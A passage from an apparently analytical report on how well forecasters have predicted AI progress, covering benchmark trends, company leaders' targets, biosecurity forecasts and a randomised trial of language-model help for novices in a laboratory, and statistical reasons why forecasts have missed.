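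Other evidence supports Naam's more general point that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed on 75% of tasks that required writing code to run finished models. METR had warned that time horizons could differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

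The level of reliability that matters to a regulator depends on the danger. A company can't replace an employee with an agent that fails a fifth of the time on 16-minute tasks, but a criminal who can try an attack a hundred times may accept an agent that fails nine times out of ten. Naam's figures are therefore a good reason to expect slower effects on jobs, but a much weaker reason to expect slower growth in misuse.

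### Company leaders and Todd's scorecard

Company leaders seldom make forecasts that anyone can score, but OpenAI came close. In autumn 2025 it announced a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that September it said it had met the goal by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than half of 2–4 hour tasks without help, so a sceptic could say OpenAI had missed the goal, though OpenAI could reply that its definition allows for human direction. A goal is also easier to meet than an ordinary forecast because the company decides how much to spend on it. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

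In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared company leaders' forecasts with those of other groups. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

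Todd gives plenty of examples of forecasts that were too slow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90bn by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100bn in July. Todd's own forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was 23% by the end of 2026. That was well above the LEAP panel's average forecast, but models reached 53% a year early.

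Todd was a participant as well as the judge. Some readers had accused him of believing company hype when he argued for fast progress in 2025, so he had a reason to want the hype to look modest. But he reports his own bad misses, and anyone can check the panel's forecasts against the results, so his account of the panel is fairly trustworthy. His verdict on company leaders is less trustworthy because it rests on public remarks, with no agreed list of which remarks to count and no rules for deciding whether they came true. Someone who picked different remarks might reach a different verdict.

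The timing of the comparison also favours his conclusion. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and he scored them in October. A forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as a model beats it, but it can't be shown to be too high until its date arrives. For example, Todd suspects that his own median forecast of $225bn for the leading AI companies' revenue was too optimistic, but it could not yet be scored when he wrote.

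His ranking of experts above superforecasters doesn't hold on every question either. In the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon was slightly higher than the experts', and they expected it to reach 8 hours two years sooner.

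## Biology: a test passed years early and a trial that found no benefit

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies on whether AI could help someone cause an epidemic. In the first, experts and generalist forecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test, and most predicted a date about five years or more too late. In the second, a different group predicted how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, and most greatly overestimated the effect.

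### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well AI can help troubleshoot experiments. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory situation, usually with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists wrote over 500 questions from their own experience and other experts reviewed them. SecureBio then removed any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web.

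Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that matched their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

The virologists scored 22.1% on a test where random guessing rarely works. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), they had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, so someone guessing at random on a list of five would get the question right one time in 32. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and their colleagues.

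Virologists normally show a failed experiment to several people, but those taking the test could not consult colleagues. The "correct" answers were also the ones a few virologists had agreed on. SecureBio thinks models do well because they have learned the combined opinion of the whole field, whereas each virologist had only their own. A team is therefore a fairer comparison than an individual, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists.

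### The forecast of 2030

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, put this question to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median respondent expected it to happen after 2030. o3 had done it by April 2025, three months before the study came out.

Some of this error was about what AI could already do. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, could beat the median virologist, but SecureBio found this out only about a year later. Williams and colleagues measured the virologist teams only after seeing how important the experts considered this threshold, so the respondents had to guess how far AI was from a score that nobody knew. Many biologists may also have known little about what the models could do. When SecureBio asked some of its own virologists whether they used language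 models in their work, all said no.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists in a test held in early 2026. The generalists gave similar answers. For an event that kills at least 100,000 people, the extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

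The experts had in effect named a warning level, and AI had crossed it before anyone could read their warning. A rule timed to the forecast of 2030 would have taken effect about five years too late. A capability trigger (a rule that takes effect when a model passes a stated test) based on this test would have applied from its first day, giving developers no notice.

The 1.5% figure is less reliable. Experts who expected AI to reach the threshold in the 2030s had to imagine it advancing much faster than they believed it would. They may have raised their estimates because of the other things such fast-moving AI could do by 2028, rather than because of the test.

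Forecasts made after AI had crossed the threshold did not show a fivefold rise in risk either. The institute's second study began some months after o3's result, and its median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. The respondents were a different group, and some of them may not have known about o3. They also disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter putting it at 1% or higher, at least 200 times as high.

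The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. In a related scenario, where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their leading models closed and protected them against attempts to get round their restrictions, and if the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen their customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk. But they have to be in place before AI reaches that level, and the same experts had expected AI to reach another level years later than it did.

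### A trial with 153 beginners

A test score is only indirect evidence that AI can help someone do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, ran a trial to test this directly (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

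Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone got safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

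Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With a difference of one person, the trial gives no real sign that the models made anyone worse. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rates for each task, including a warm-up and an extension:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
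|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference on the cell-growing task came close to significance, and it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

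So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

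### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table also includes the assumptions Active Site used to decide how many people to recruit.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
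|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumptions | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose median forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it is strong evidence against the large one that most people expected. If the true success rate with language models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer people finishing would have been about one in a million. Even at the 16% that superforecasters predicted, it would have been about 1 in 280.

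The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated beginners. They expected 30% to finish with the internet alone, more than four times the actual figure, and language models to raise this by only a third. The superforecasters expected the models to double the success rate. People who have done this work for years may forget how hard it was at first. However, there were only 17 virologists, and none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

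Domain experts expected more progress than superforecasters here, as they had in the 2022 tournament. Their higher expectations made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology in the tournament, but less accurate on AI here.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The group's median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

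### Why the test and the trial disagree

A benchmark score measures what a model can do by itself on questions with known answers. The model's effect in the real world also depends on the person using it, who has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the advice.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues falls between the test and the trial. They gave novices biology problems to solve on paper or on a computer, including questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so novices missed out on some of the models' ability even in tasks that involved no lab work. Only ten people did the written tests, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

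Participants in the laboratory trial probably didn't make full use of the models' abilities either. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, which most questions on the Virology Capabilities Test depend on. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, participants with language models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them grew more convinced that the models would have helped.

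Completing all three core tasks is also much harder than completing one. If the success rates of 69%, 16% and 18% were independent, only 2% of people would complete all three. The actual figure was higher, presumably because capable people tended to succeed at several tasks. But good advice about growing cells does little to raise the share who complete all three when most people fail at the next task.

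Some commentators saw the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to learn from text. If so, better models would not help beginners much. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together very different skills. They estimate that beginners can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial partly supports them, because over half the beginners grew cells without AI, a task that supposedly requires a lot of tacit knowledge. This was far more than Active Site had expected.

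A simpler explanation is that the models often gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. Of the 60 people with language models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many of those 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. Only 29 people ended up using materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

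So 41% of the people who started with a workable plan succeeded. If all 60 had started with one and done equally well, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may have been more capable in other ways. SecureBio, which did the analysis with the research organisation RAND, also made the test that the trial seemed to undermine, so it has some interest in attributing the trial's result to the models of the time. Still, the notebooks are good evidence of what people did, and choosing the materials required no manual skill.

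### Would newer models help more?

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. If so, a new trial could find a larger benefit. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the trial, but no one appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

The forecasters don't expect much from a repeat of the trial. After learning the first result, they predicted that 7% of people with language models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. For 2026, half of them gave a figure between 6% and 7.5%. That range amounts to about one participant in a group of 77, and chance alone could easily move the result by three points. So much agreement is surprising among people who had recently been wrong by about 20 points. They seem to have moved their forecasts to the last known result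 and added a little.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* covers a December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which gives some evidence that AI does help novices. The institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus if they had AI as well as the internet. Zhang and colleagues also found a large benefit for writing plans. The institute's novices could also succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, but this does not by itself prove that the model made the difference, because some of Active Site's beginners succeeded without one.

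Researchers have been making written tests more like real laboratory work. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about new models. One newer benchmark uses 149 changes that scientists made when adapting published procedures to their own experiments. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of nine models scored 59.2% on it and the others scored between 34% and 47%. This is a harder test of practical judgement, but it doesn't test whether a model can help a beginner complete the experiment.

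Trials are much slower than benchmarks. Active Site's trial took four people over a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million. AI companies released four new leading models during the trial. One of its organisers, writing for METR (2026), recommends running such trials about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. A trial with beginners can't show whether AI helps experts, and trials with experts would be even harder to run.

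Until recently, companies could use benchmarks to help rule out danger, because a model that knew less than the experts was unlikely to be much help to a would-be attacker. Models now outscore the experts, so benchmarks can no longer help in this way, but a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

Companies have had to act without knowing how much their models would help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025, OpenAI raised its danger rating for biological and similar weapons, a step the AI Digest forecasters had thought unlikely. In September 2026, R&D World reported that Anthropic had judged that its Fable 5.1 model might make it easier for someone with a basic technical background to make biological or chemical weapons. When a general user's biology question is flagged, Anthropic sends it to a different model.

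The organiser writing for METR thinks companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. The filters that block dangerous questions probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waited for that result would have to either leave its model in use without them for months or delay the release.

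## Why the forecasts were wrong, and how general the error is

The laboratory trial with beginners shows that forecasters sometimes expect too much of AI. Most of their well-known errors are underestimates, but those are a biased sample. People still discuss the 2021 forecast of 12.7% on MATH, but rarely mention that the same forecasters came within 4 points on two other benchmarks. It therefore makes sense to check whether forecasters generally underestimate AI before looking for causes.

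### Counting every question

The best check is a long list of questions written in advance and scored in full. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned such a list from Metaculus, which ran it as the AI Progress Tournament, with prize money. Its 111 questions covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, which taken together showed no sign of bias. The results fell evenly across the forecasters' percentiles, as they should when forecasts are neither too high nor too low.

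Forecasters made two opposite errors, which cancelled out. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications. Their forecasts for economic measures were slightly too high, but not by more than chance could explain.

Some of the overestimates have little to do with AI. One of the computing measures was a ranking of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The biggest errors on computing came from a spike in graphics chip prices, probably caused by pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The number of new papers in a six-month period depends heavily on conference deadlines. The underestimate on benchmarks is harder to dismiss. Most of the questions came due before the release of GPT-4 or very soon after it, so the boom that followed can't fully explain the error.

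The forecasts weren't very informative. Metaculus scores a numerical forecast by comparing the probability density it gave to the true value with the density of a flat distribution. The average score in the tournament corresponds to a density about 1.6 times the flat one, compared with about 4.5 times for all numerical questions on the site. A Metaculus employee called this comparison a bit unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus.

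### A million forecasts

A much larger study, *The knowability of the future* (PNAS, 2026), found that collective forecasts are generally reliable. It covers about a million resolved questions from Metaculus and three prediction markets, where people bet on events. Michael Gilead's group at Tel Aviv University collected the forecasts from a ten-year period, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Events with a forecast probability of p% happened about p% of the time, and this was already true a quarter of the way through the time a question was open.

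But forecasters can be well calibrated over a million questions and still be badly calibrated on one subject. Suppose they give a 50% chance to each of 500 election events and 500 technology events. If 70% of the election events and 30% of the technology events happen, then half of all the events happen, and the forecasters look perfectly calibrated even though they were off by 20 percentage points on each subject.

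Gilead's group found errors of this kind. NEWSru.co.il reports that forecasters underestimated the chances of election events and overestimated those of events involving war, international relations and technology. The technology result seems to contradict the Metaculus tournament, but both can be right, partly because "technology" covers far more than AI. The types of question also differ. Betting questions about technology are often about whether a company will do something by a deadline, and companies miss deadlines. Benchmark questions are about how high the best score will be, so the forecast can be too low if just one developer does well.

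### Could the scores be inflated?

Another possibility is that the forecasters judged the models correctly and the benchmark scores overstated what the models could do. Developers train their models on text from the internet, where the questions in MATH and MMLU have been available for years, so a model may have been trained on the answers. Steinhardt's contest excluded systems trained on the test questions, but a developer can't easily be sure that the training data contains no copies of them.

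Leaks of test problems into training data inflate some scores. In 2024 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored several points lower on them than on the originals, though the leading models did about equally well on both. Google had earlier run a smaller check on Minerva, changing the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and found no clear drop. A leak that added a few points would explain only a small part of the error in a forecast that was 38 points too low.

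Leaks also can't explain success on new questions. The 2025 Olympiad problems were new to both the contestants and the models, and the Navier–Stokes problem had no existing answer that could have leaked.

Companies may also train their models in the skills a popular benchmark tests, without copying its questions. The gains are then real but narrower than they look. That is a reason to doubt what a high score means outside the test, but whether forecasters predicted the score is a separate question.

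### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals were still struggling to hire enough radiologists.

Hinton was nearly right about reading images. In 2017 a team at Stanford reported that its program detected pneumonia in chest X-rays slightly better than the average of four radiologists. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and discuss difficult cases with other doctors, and a hospital that replaced them would have to settle who is responsible for a missed tumour. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

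The predictions about driverless cars were worse. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In the same year, Ford said it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels by 2021. Neither happened on time. For most of that period the cars weren't good enough, so slow regulators and nervous customers can't explain all of the delay.

Musk and Ford were selling cars and had no financial incentive to forecast accurately, but these cases still show that people don't always underestimate AI. Forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise and, more recently, how quickly mathematical discoveries would come and company revenue would grow. But they have often predicted too early a date for AI taking over a whole job, or overestimated how much it would help an untrained person in a laboratory.

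### What the S-curve explains

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, which is steepest in the middle, so a percentage point represents different amounts of progress at different places on the curve.

Log-odds correct for much of this. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1−p)), which is −2.2 at 10%, 0 at 50% and 2.2 at 90%. If ability improves steadily and the score follows a standard S-curve, the log-odds rise in a straight line. Here are the first results of the 2021 contest on that scale:

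| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score (log-odds) | 6.9% (−2.60) | 44% (−0.24) |
| Forecast for June 2022 | 12.7% (−1.93) | 57.1% (0.29) |
| Result in June 2022 | 50.3% (0.01) | 67.5% (0.73) |
| Expected move in log-odds | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Actual move in log-odds | 2.61 | 0.97 |

On MATH, the gain was about 7.5 times what forecasters expected when measured in percentage points, and 3.9 times when measured in log-odds. The S-shaped curve of benchmark scores therefore makes the miss look worse than it was, but does not fully explain it. On MMLU, the gain was about 1.8 times the forecast on either scale, because those scores were near the middle of the curve.

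The MMLU figure depends heavily on the starting point. A forecaster who started from the improved GPT-3's 53.9% was expecting a move of 0.13, but the actual move was 0.57, or 4.4 times as much. From that starting point, forecasters did no better on MMLU than on MATH. Correcting for the 25% that a model can score by guessing has a much smaller effect, lowering the original ratio only to 1.7.

The contestants' median forecasts for MATH in effect followed an S-curve, but one that was too shallow. Up to 2025, they rose fairly steadily in log-odds, by between 0.5 and 0.9 a year. The contestants expected a total rise of 2.68 by June 2025, and the models achieved almost all of it by June 2022. Between March 2021 and September 2024, the best score rose by about 1.6 a year in log-odds, while the forecasts implied about 0.6.

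The same scale helps explain the driverless cars. Suppose a car completes 99% of its miles without a serious mistake, and the public will accept only one serious mistake in a million miles. The log-odds have to rise by 9.2, from 4.6 to 13.8. The entire rise on MATH, from 6.9% to 94.8%, was only 5.5. A demonstration that goes well 99% of the time can leave most of the work still to do, and viewers can't easily tell.

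### Several inputs growing at once

AI capabilities rose so steeply partly because developers use more computing power each year and also use it more efficiently. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the computing power used in large training runs doubles about every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a sixth each year. These gains multiply, so together they have the same effect as increasing computing power about 15-fold every year. Over three years, a forecaster who considered only computing power would expect a 16-fold increase, but the combined effect was about 3,400-fold.

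The factor of six is very uncertain. To separate algorithms from computing power, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that share a training recipe and differ only in scale. They had enough data on three, all Meta's Llama models. The central estimates were 4, 5 and 20, and the full range ran from 1 (no algorithmic progress) to 50.

Training data is a third input. Forecasters who reason from only one input will usually underestimate the pace of progress. This happened with the MATH paper's estimate, which considered only model size, and with the 2022 tournament team that reasoned from training costs. But this mistake can't explain everyone's errors, because a trend in benchmark scores already reflects all the inputs, and a forecaster could extend it without knowing what caused it.

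### New methods arrive in steps

Trends change when researchers find a new method. One such method was having models write out their working, which contributed to Minerva's score on the MATH benchmark. Another came in September 2024 with o1, the first reasoning model.

Ho and colleagues tested how much the second step would have upset a forecast by extending the trend in a combined measure of ability from the start of September 2024, which they chose as the worst possible moment. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year, and every model that set a new record in that time was a reasoning model.

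The timing doesn't quite support the idea that reasoning models caused progress to speed up. When Ho and colleagues used a program to find when the trend changed, the result was April 2024, about five months before o1 was released. The best models improved by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 afterwards. But the program reported an acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data that contained none. METR's time horizons also seemed to grow faster from 2024, which makes a real acceleration more likely. However, the two measures are not independent, because they cover many of the same models.

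When progress comes in occasional jumps, it is also easy to get forecasts several years ahead wrong. Suppose that each year there is a 30% chance that someone finds a method worth 30 points on a benchmark, and that scores otherwise stay the same. The correct median forecast for next year is no change. Over three years, the chance of at least one new method is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, so the correct median forecast is a gain of 30 points. A forecaster who counts only the methods she can already describe will predict no change in either case, which will usually be right for one year but wrong for three.

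### The forecasters' own habits

Some of the error comes from anchoring, in which forecasters tend to start from the current best score and move too little from it. One contestant suspected Hypermind's forecasters of this. The AI Digest forecasts for FrontierMath also fit the pattern, since they were too low before OpenAI announced o3's score and too high afterwards. But forecasters who weren't anchoring would also have raised their forecasts on hearing the news.

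Forecasters' ranges are also too narrow. When calibrated forecasters overestimate a result, it should fall below their 10th percentile a fifth of the time. In the Metaculus tournament, it did so more than half the time. Forecasts that were too low were also overconfident. The contest range for MATH in 2025, about 40% to 60%, is 0.8 wide in log-odds, and the result was 2.5 log-odds above the top of that range. The limit in Hypermind's software may explain some of that gap, but surely not all.

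The third habit is to expect a fast trend to slow down, as the 2022 tournament's participants did with the efficiency of training an image classifier. This expectation has sometimes been right for AI. Steinhardt allowed for a slowdown on MATH in 2022, and his forecast for 2023 was still 3 points too high. Had he extended the trend in full, it would have been about 15 points too high.

It is hard to say how much each habit matters, because different reasoning can lead to much the same forecast. In 2021, one forecaster might have anchored on 6.9% and expected a slowdown, while another might have thought carefully and believed, as many well-informed people did, that language models were bad at mathematics.

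### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If some abilities appear without warning as models get larger, even careful forecasters can't predict them from the scores of smaller models. In 2022 Jason Wei, then at Google, and colleagues collected many examples of what they called emergent abilities, which small models lack and large ones have. GPT-3's score on MMLU looks like one, because its smaller versions did no better than guessing.

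Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the way researchers score the tests creates many of these jumps. Suppose that a model has to give a ten-digit answer, that it gets each digit right with the same probability, and that the scorer accepts only a perfect answer:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
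| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy on single digits can improve smoothly from 50% to 70% while its test score stays close to zero. When accuracy then rises to 95%, the score goes from 3% to 60%, and the model seems to have suddenly learned arithmetic. Schaeffer's group found that more than 90% of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two coarse scoring methods.

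If this is right, a forecaster should find a measure that gives partial credit, extrapolate its trend, and work out what that implies for the all-or-nothing score. This would make the sudden jump predictable, at least in principle.

There are two good objections. The first is that the coarse score is often the one that matters. A bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten goes to the wrong account, and a laboratory procedure with one fatal mistake produces nothing. For the person affected, the ability does arrive suddenly, even if the model was improving gradually. The second is that finer scoring doesn't remove every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2024 that on some tests models do no better than guessing until their general error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even when the scoring is continuous. In the same year Schaeffer and others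 found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong option, as well as to the right one.

Schaeffer's argument is persuasive about many of the original examples, but the MATH forecasts would still have been wrong if forecasters had applied it. The dispute is about what happens when developers make the same kind of model larger, and most of Minerva's gain came from changes in method. Partial credit might have shown that the models of 2021 were closer to solving the problems than the 6.9% score suggested, but it could not have shown that Google was about to combine better training text with majority voting.

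However the dispute is resolved, forecasts that start from a score near the bottom of the scale deserve caution. Going from 1% to 2% is a change of 0.7 in log-odds, about as much as the contestants expected on MATH in a year, and a few lucky answers can produce it on a small benchmark. Ho and colleagues think their statistical method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Forecasts based on those estimates will tend to underestimate progress on the hardest tests, which are often the ones regulators most want to know about.

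### Forecasting by formula

Forecasting with a formula avoids anchoring and the human tendency to lower a forecast when a trend looks too steep. In the 2022 tournament, even a simple extension of the trend beat individual forecasters. More elaborate formulas are designed to use what is known about S-curves.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods. The two simplest fit an S-curve directly to the best benchmark scores, using either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The other four first fit a straight line from date or computing power to a general measure of ability, then an S-curve from that measure to the benchmark score. One measure of ability was the Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, based here on website users' choices of the better of two models' answers. The other was the first principal component, the weighted mix of benchmark scores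 that best captures the differences between models.

They tested each formula by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The typical errors for the best models, in percentage points, were:

| Route to the benchmark score | From computing power | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
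| Through principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two most accurate formulas both started from a model's release date. The date is a proxy for everything that improves over time, including algorithms, which a measure of computing power leaves out. The small errors are less impressive than they look, because some test periods lasted only two months.

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the route from date to Elo rating, because almost every leading model has a public rating. They predicted scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks that also appeared in the AI Digest survey, which makes it possible to compare the formula with people:

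| Benchmark | Formula | AI Digest median | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula and the human forecasters made nearly the same errors, predicting scores that were too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench. This counts against the idea that anchoring or excessive caution caused the Cybench miss, since neither affects a formula. Models improved faster on Cybench's tasks than the earlier data suggested.

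On RE-Bench, the human forecasters were almost exactly right, while the formula's forecast was far too low. The formula used scores from METR, which had not put much effort into getting the best out of each model, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that this might make the forecast too conservative. They expected a score of 1, the level of human experts, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The result fell inside that interval, but the interval was so wide that most results would have.

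These scores depend a lot on developers' effort. With a simple set of tools, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Other developers reached 62% with the same model by building a better system around it. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made a second forecast for agents with only the simple tools, which was 54% instead of 87%. Forecasting a benchmark record requires predicting how much effort developers will make as well as how good the models will be.

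The forecasters also assumed that a perfect score was possible on SWE-bench Verified. If a benchmark contains faulty problems, scores level off below 100%, and a forecast that ignores this will be too high near the top. This may have contributed to the miss, though we can't confirm it from the forecast alone.

### Combining the benchmarks

Ho and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using many benchmarks at once. They give each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that the log-odds of the model's score are α(C − D), where α measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and one a unit below scores 12%. They then find the values that best fit 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This gives GPT-4 an ability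 of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The main advantage of the combined scale is that it gives forecasters a longer series. MATH went from almost impossible to almost saturated in three and a half years, so forecasters never had much of a trend to work with before the benchmark stopped being useful. On the combined scale, new benchmarks replace old ones as they become saturated. The ability of the best models on this scale has risen in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

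A single number for overall ability leaves out a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's models do better on coding than their overall ability predicts, and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. A forecast of general ability is therefore only a first step for a regulator worried about one specific danger.

### When extrapolation works

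Extrapolation has worked best on broad measures, over about a year, with scores in the middle of the range. The forecast for the combined scale was only slightly off, even when it began just before reasoning models arrived. An earlier study by David Owen, which Pimpale and colleagues cite, found that computing power could predict average performance over a large set of tasks but not performance on individual tasks. Averages are easier to predict because surprises partly cancel out. In 2025, for example, a lower-than-expected score on SWE-bench Verified offset some of the higher-than-expected score on Cybench.

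Extrapolating from past scores works badly on a new benchmark that no model can yet do, and on an old one where models already score close to the maximum. Forecasters can't use it at all where no series of AI results exists, as with the Olympiad gold medal and the Millennium problems. Even a reliable trend in scores is not enough to predict what the scores will mean for a laboratory or a hospital.

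Even with a series of past measurements, a forecaster has to decide how much of it to use, and that choice can matter more than the statistical uncertainty. Suppose a regulator is worried about a capability 1.65 units above the best model of the day. At 0.55 units a year, it is three years away, and the 95% interval for the rate gives a range of 2.5 to 3.7 years. The rate from before April 2024 gives 4.7 years and the rate since then gives 2.4, both outside that range. A careful forecaster in early 2024 had only the slower rate, and would have expected the capability to take almost twice as long as the faster rate implies.

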